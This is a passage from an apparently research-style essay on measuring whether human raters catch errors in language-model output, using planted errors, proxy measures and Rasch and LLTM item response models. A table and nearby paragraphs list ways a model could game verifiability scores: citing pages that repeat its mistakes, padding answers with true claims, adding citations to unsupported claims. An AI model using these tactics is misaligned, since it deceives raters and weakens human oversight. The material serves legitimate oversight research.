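The most obvious way to avoid the circularity is to find the natural errors by other means, such as running thorough tests or giving experts plenty of time, so that raters' verdicts don't affect which errors count. A second opinion from someone similar is weaker evidence, because nobody knows which of the two people is right. For example, in McAleese and colleagues' study, a second person marked down 6% of the "flawless" answers.

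Even good ground truth leaves out errors that nobody can find, and raters would probably miss these too. Suppose experts find 95 of the 100 easy errors from the earlier example and 50 of the 100 hard ones. Ordinary raters would catch an average of 76 + 10 = 86 of these 145 errors, or 59%, compared with only 50% of all 200. The measured gap between types of parts may also be too small, because a type wouldn't appear in the results at all if the experts missed every error in it.

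Kasner and colleagues' results suggest that such omissions are common in prose. They also checked six language models' annotations of these texts and of news articles in which experts had marked propaganda techniques, and judged about half of the annotations correct. Even when they ignored the category of each annotation, only 51% of the text in these correct annotations overlapped with what people had marked. Using the human annotations as ground truth would therefore have counted many of the models' correct annotations as false alarms.

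Circularity is less of a problem for code and formal proofs, because fatigue and persuasive explanations don't affect tests or proof checkers. For claims in prose, a reasonable compromise is to combine several sources of ground truth and report how many errors each one found that the others missed.

### Rates that change with training

Most of these methods measure how well raters check a model's outputs at one point in time. Training on the raters' approval can change the outputs, so miss rates measured before training may no longer apply. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, for example, the miss rate for programs rose after RLHF.

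The 200-error example shows that this can happen even if no error becomes harder to catch. Before training, raters catch 50% of the mix of easy and hard errors. Suppose training then removes exactly the errors that rater A caught. Of the 100 that remain, 80 are hard and 20 are easy, so a new rater catches only 32 of them, not the 50 expected from the old rate. If training also made the remaining errors more convincing, the rate would fall further.

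A detection rate can fail outside the conditions in which it was measured, just as Bridgman's pressure gauges failed beyond the range in which people had tested them. Researchers therefore need to measure it again after training, with held-out raters and outputs from the new model. Testing the same raters on a fixed set of older errors would show whether they have changed, for example through practice.

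Features chosen in advance also need to be tested again after further training. Suppose raters check cited claims well at first because the model cites only pages that it has copied from. If training rewards citations, the model may start adding them to claims that the pages don't support. Those claims would still look easy to check because they have citations, but raters who trust a citation without opening it would miss more of the errors.

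## Where the measures agree, where they differ, and how to combine them

Like citation scores, all of the other measures can improve without errors becoming any easier to catch:

| Measure | Unit scored | Needs people? | Exists before anyone looks for errors? | What it leaves out | How a model could score better without being easier to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate for planted errors | Any part where an error can be planted | Yes | No | Errors unlike the planted ones, and false alarms | Sound so doubtful that raters flag everything |
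| Time to verify | Any part | Yes | No | Whether the verdict is right | Sound so plausible that raters accept at once |
| Citation precision and recall | Sentence and its citations | No, a model can judge | Yes | Whether the source is right and whether anyone opens it | Cite pages that repeat its mistakes |
| Cyclomatic complexity | Function | No | Yes | What the code is meant to do | Spread the same logic over more functions |
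| Readability score | Piece of code | Only to train the scoring model | Yes | Whether readers understand the code | Add blank lines and shorten the others |
| Step depth | Reasoning step | No | Yes | How hard each step is | Leave out steps |
| Balanced verifiability score | Answer with its explanation | Yes, or models in their place | No | Which steps the raters checked | Support right answers with faulty but convincing steps |

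Padding an answer with easily checked true claims improves any verifiability score averaged over its parts. But Bańka and Chudziak showed that this padding also makes a busy reviewer less likely to check a false claim.

Measures of error detection and checking time sometimes agree. People using the graph layout tested by Zhou and colleagues gave the most correct verdicts and, by a small margin, had the shortest average time. Other experiments found conflicts between measures. Readers of ChatGPT's explanations worked faster but caught fewer of its mistakes. Deep research agents cited pages that were on the right topic but didn't support the claim. Developers noticed problems more often in complex code than in simple code.

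Even measures based on the same verdicts can rank outputs differently. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates an AI's answers to science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. One group of 25 people saw the model's full reasoning, and another saw arguments for and against each answer. Both groups had a balanced score of 60%. The paper's figures imply that people who saw the reasoning flagged 45% of the wrong answers and 24% of the right ones, while people who saw both sides flagged 53% and 32%. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the gap in detection could be due to chance. If it is real, the better format depends on whether a missed error is worse than a false alarm.

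### Running a check and describing the text

Software can compute complexity and readability exactly, but that doesn't make them checks of the code. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* uses programs to help predict people's preferences in 42 tasks, such as whether maintainers accept a code change or readers upvote a story, and originally called the programs' outputs verifiable features. Two reviewers objected that "checkable via code" doesn't mean verifiable, so the researchers sorted all 940 features by a stricter definition in an October 2026 audit.

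A feature is executable if running a fixed procedure certifies a stated property of the item, for example that code compiles or passes its tests, or that an answer matches a reference. Surface features are statistics of the text, such as its length or a readability count. Of the 940 features, 918 were surface features, 17 were executable and 5 were metadata or scores from trained models. All 17 executable features came from running tests on code changes on GitHub.

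One of the surface features was supposed to measure plot structure and causality in stories. The program that computes it adds up three terms:

0.4 × length score + 0.3 × paragraph score + 0.3 × escalation score.

The escalation score is 0.8 if words ending in "-ed" or "-ing" stay about as frequent after the first third of the story, and 0.5 otherwise. Any text of 1,500 words in 24 paragraphs gets an overall score of at least 0.85, and no text can score above 0.94. Shuffling the paragraphs of such a text would ruin the plot but could lower the overall score by at most 0.09.

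Readability counts are surface features in the same sense. Anyone who counts the blank lines in a program gets the same number, but that number doesn't show whether the program works. Cyclomatic complexity is arguably a surface feature too. It is an exact property of the code's structure, but a correct program and a wrong one can have the same complexity.

Surface features can still make useful predictions. The researchers predicted whether a solution to a competition maths problem took the same approach as the official solution. They scored the predictions by how often a solution that took the official approach ranked above one that didn't, where guessing would score 0.5. Whether the final answer matched the official key scored 0.649 alone. The surface features scored 0.706, and adding the answer check didn't change that score. The researchers conclude that the way a solution is written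 already indicates whether its answer is right. This result is about the approach a solution takes, so it doesn't establish that surface features predict which errors raters miss.

Executable checks also apply to few items in many fields. The researchers could run tests for 3.7% of the code changes and compare a company's stated figures with its official filings for 0.6% of press releases. Most parts of most answers therefore need some other measure, but surface features may not be enough. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) reports that earlier studies found that surface complexity only weakly predicts the difficulty of medical exam questions.

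### One model for several measures

The simplest way to combine measures is to rate an output on several scales and add up the ratings. *VEX-Bench* (2026) has a language model score misleading articles on five dimensions of verification complexity. One dimension runs from 1 for pure opinion to 5 for an article full of claims that evidence could refute. Adding such ratings requires weights, which the ratings don't determine. It's also unclear whether a high rating on a scale like this one should raise or lower the total, because an article full of checkable claims also gives a reviewer more to check.

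Test designers have a method that estimates the weights from data. In an item response model, each person has a skill and each test question has a difficulty, both on the same scale. Applied to rater *i* and error *j*, the simplest version, the Rasch model, is

log-odds that rater *i* catches error *j* = θ<sub>*i*</sub> − δ<sub>*j*</sub>,

where θ<sub>*i*</sub> is the rater's skill and δ<sub>*j*</sub> is the error's difficulty. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so 0 means a 50% chance, 1 means 73% and −1 means 27%. Adding the same number to every skill and every difficulty changes nothing, so researchers usually set the average skill to zero.

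This model can rank errors that raters have already looked for, but it can't predict the difficulty of a new one. Gerhard Fischer's linear logistic test model, from 1973, can, because it treats difficulty as a weighted sum of features. *A Method of Q-Matrix Validation for the Linear Logistic Test Model* explains that the aim was to measure how much each mental operation adds to a question's difficulty. For local verifiability, the features could be the proxies from earlier sections:

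δ<sub>*j*</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>*j*</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>*X*<sub>*j*</sub> + β<sub>3</sub>*D*<sub>*j*</sub> + ε<sub>*j*</sub>.

*U* is 1 if the part needs an outside source but cites none, and 0 otherwise. *X* is cyclomatic complexity minus one for code, and zero for anything else. *D* is step depth. The weights β come from the raters' verdicts. The last term, ε, stands for everything about the error that the features don't capture, and was not in Fischer's model.

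Leaving out ε makes the results look more certain than they are. In *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*, Loe, Sun and colleagues (2018) had 570 people complete series such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Five kinds of rule, such as noticing that two series alternate, explained 69% of the variance in difficulty across 49 questions. All five had a significant effect when the model left out ε. Adding ε made the model fit much better, but the standard errors grew and one effect was no longer significant. The standard deviation of ε, the part of the difficulty that the rules didn't explain, was about 1, enough to change a 50% chance of success to 27% or 73%.

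Other tests gave similar results. *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment* (2013) cites a reading test for teachers in which features such as complex syntax and required knowledge explained about 65% of the variance. In *Exploring the Influence of Item Characteristics in a Spatial Reasoning Task*, the features explained about 88%, but a statistical test still rejected the model without ε. Test designers often write questions around the features they plan to study, so features of a language model's errors will probably explain less.

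### Skill and suspicion

A rater who flags everything catches every error, so a model fitted only to errors would give that rater the highest possible skill. To prevent this, experimenters need to include correct versions of the parts and fit a second equation for the log-odds that a rater accepts them. This equation needs its own rater and difficulty terms, because confirming a right statement can be hard for different reasons than refuting a wrong one. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that when models checked answers, harder problems made them worse at recognising right answers but had much less effect on how well they caught wrong ones.

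The average of the two predicted probabilities is the balanced score from the first section. Neither equation accounts for a rater who is tired or distracted on a given day. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) gives this situational noise its own term, alongside item difficulty and annotator habits. Estimating that noise would require the same raters to judge similar parts on different days.

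### Fitting the model and testing it

An experimenter could fit the model as follows:

1. Choose the features before looking at any verdicts.
2. Plant errors by a fixed rule in parts that vary in citation, complexity and depth. If every deep step in the sample lacks a citation, the data can't separate the two effects.
3. Show each rater many parts, some with an error and some without, and show each part to several raters. Nobody should see both versions of the same part.
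4. Find the skills and weights that make the observed verdicts most probable.

The number of planted errors limits the precision of the weights more than the number of raters does. Suppose half of *n* planted errors are in uncited claims, and ε has a standard deviation of σ. Even with unlimited raters, the standard error of the weight for a missing citation is about 2σ/√*n*. If σ is 1, that is 0.32 for 40 errors and 0.10 for 400.

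The first test uses new planted errors and held-out raters, so the model can't succeed by fitting the quirks of the original group. Of the errors that the model gives a 70% chance of detection, the new raters should catch about 70%. The model should also predict better than a baseline that gives every error the average detection rate.

The second test uses natural errors, which experts or thorough tests have found independently. The mix of error types may differ between natural and planted errors, which would change the overall detection rate even if each type were equally hard to catch in both. In *Critical or Compliant?*, people reported an error in 39% of explanations with a planted omission, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented fact. With equal numbers of each, the average is 58%. But in explanations that six models wrote without planted errors, omissions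 made up roughly 56–68% of the errors that GPT-5.2 identified. If 62% of natural errors are omissions and the rest are evenly divided, the expected detection rate is 50%. Adding error type to the model as a feature would correct for this difference.

Searches of preprints from 2024 onwards found no study that fitted such a model to people checking a language model's output, with citation, complexity and depth as predictors. A few studies come close:

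- *Critical or Compliant?* predicts whether people report an error from its type and the tone of the explanation. Confident wording lowered the log-odds by 0.49, enough to turn a 50% chance into 38%. Each of the 800 participants judged only one item, so the model has no term for a rater's skill.
- Palod and colleagues allow for differences between people and between problems, but their predictor is the kind of explanation.
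- Xi and colleagues have one term for the model that planted an error and another for the model that searched for it. These resemble difficulty and skill, but the raters are not people.
- *Bayesian item response models for citizen science ecological data* (2020) uses Fischer's approach for volunteers who identify animals in photographs. It explains difficulty by factors such as the camera and the species.

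The method may still be suitable despite the lack of a direct example. Its statistics are standard, but few experiments have collected verdicts on individual parts from raters who each judged many parts.

### Scoring the Harwick answer

The answer in the first section had four parts: the cited volume of the reservoir, the calculation of 120 days, the line of code and the uncited judgement about a hosepipe ban. Suppose an experiment had produced these weights, which are invented:

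δ = −1.5 + 2.5*U* + 0.5*X* + 0.3*D*.

The calculation has no citation, but it doesn't need one because a rater can redo the division, so *U* is 0. The same is true of the code, which a rater can run. The code has a cyclomatic complexity of two, so *X* is 1. Suppose also that ε has a standard deviation of 1 and that each predicted difficulty has a standard error of 0.5 because the weights are uncertain. The total standard deviation is √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12, which gives these results for a rater of average skill:

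| Part | *U* | *X* | *D* | Difficulty | Chance of catching an error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited volume | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 82% | 33–98% |
| Calculation | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.2 | 77% | 27–97% |
| Line of code | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.0 | 73% | 23–96% |
| Hosepipe judgement | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 27% | 4–77% |

The ranges are so wide that the order of the first three parts means little. If we ignore the uncertainty in the weights, there is only a 64% chance that an error in the code is harder to catch than one in the cited volume. The corresponding chance for the hosepipe judgement is 96%, so we can use the model to identify the part that most needs attention, but not to rank the others.

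A rater one unit above average in skill would also have a 92% chance of catching an error in the volume and a 50% chance of catching one in the hosepipe judgement. If an average rater accepts the right version of the volume 95% of the time and the right version of the judgement 85% of the time, the balanced scores for that rater are 88% and 56%.

The 27% predicted for the hosepipe judgement is extrapolated from other uncited claims. Nobody can test it until a study provides ground truth by establishing which measure requires the fewest resources. It also relies on the assumption that raters treat the judgement like an uncited fact, but they may treat opinions differently.

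An experimenter could test the prediction for the code by planting bugs in it. Changing `draw > 0` to `draw >= 0` makes the line crash when the town draws no water. Swapping `volume` and `draw` in the division makes nearly every result wrong. Both bugs leave the complexity at two, so the model gives them the same 73% chance of detection. The first is probably much harder to notice, and that difference is part of ε.

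Suppose 20 raters of average skill look at the first bug and eight catch it. That 40% detection rate has log-odds of −0.41, with a variance of 1/(20 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.21. The model's prediction from the features has log-odds of 1.0 and a variance of 1.25. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives the 20 verdicts about six times as much weight as the prediction. The combined log-odds are −0.20, or a 45% chance of detection, with a 95% range of 26–65%.
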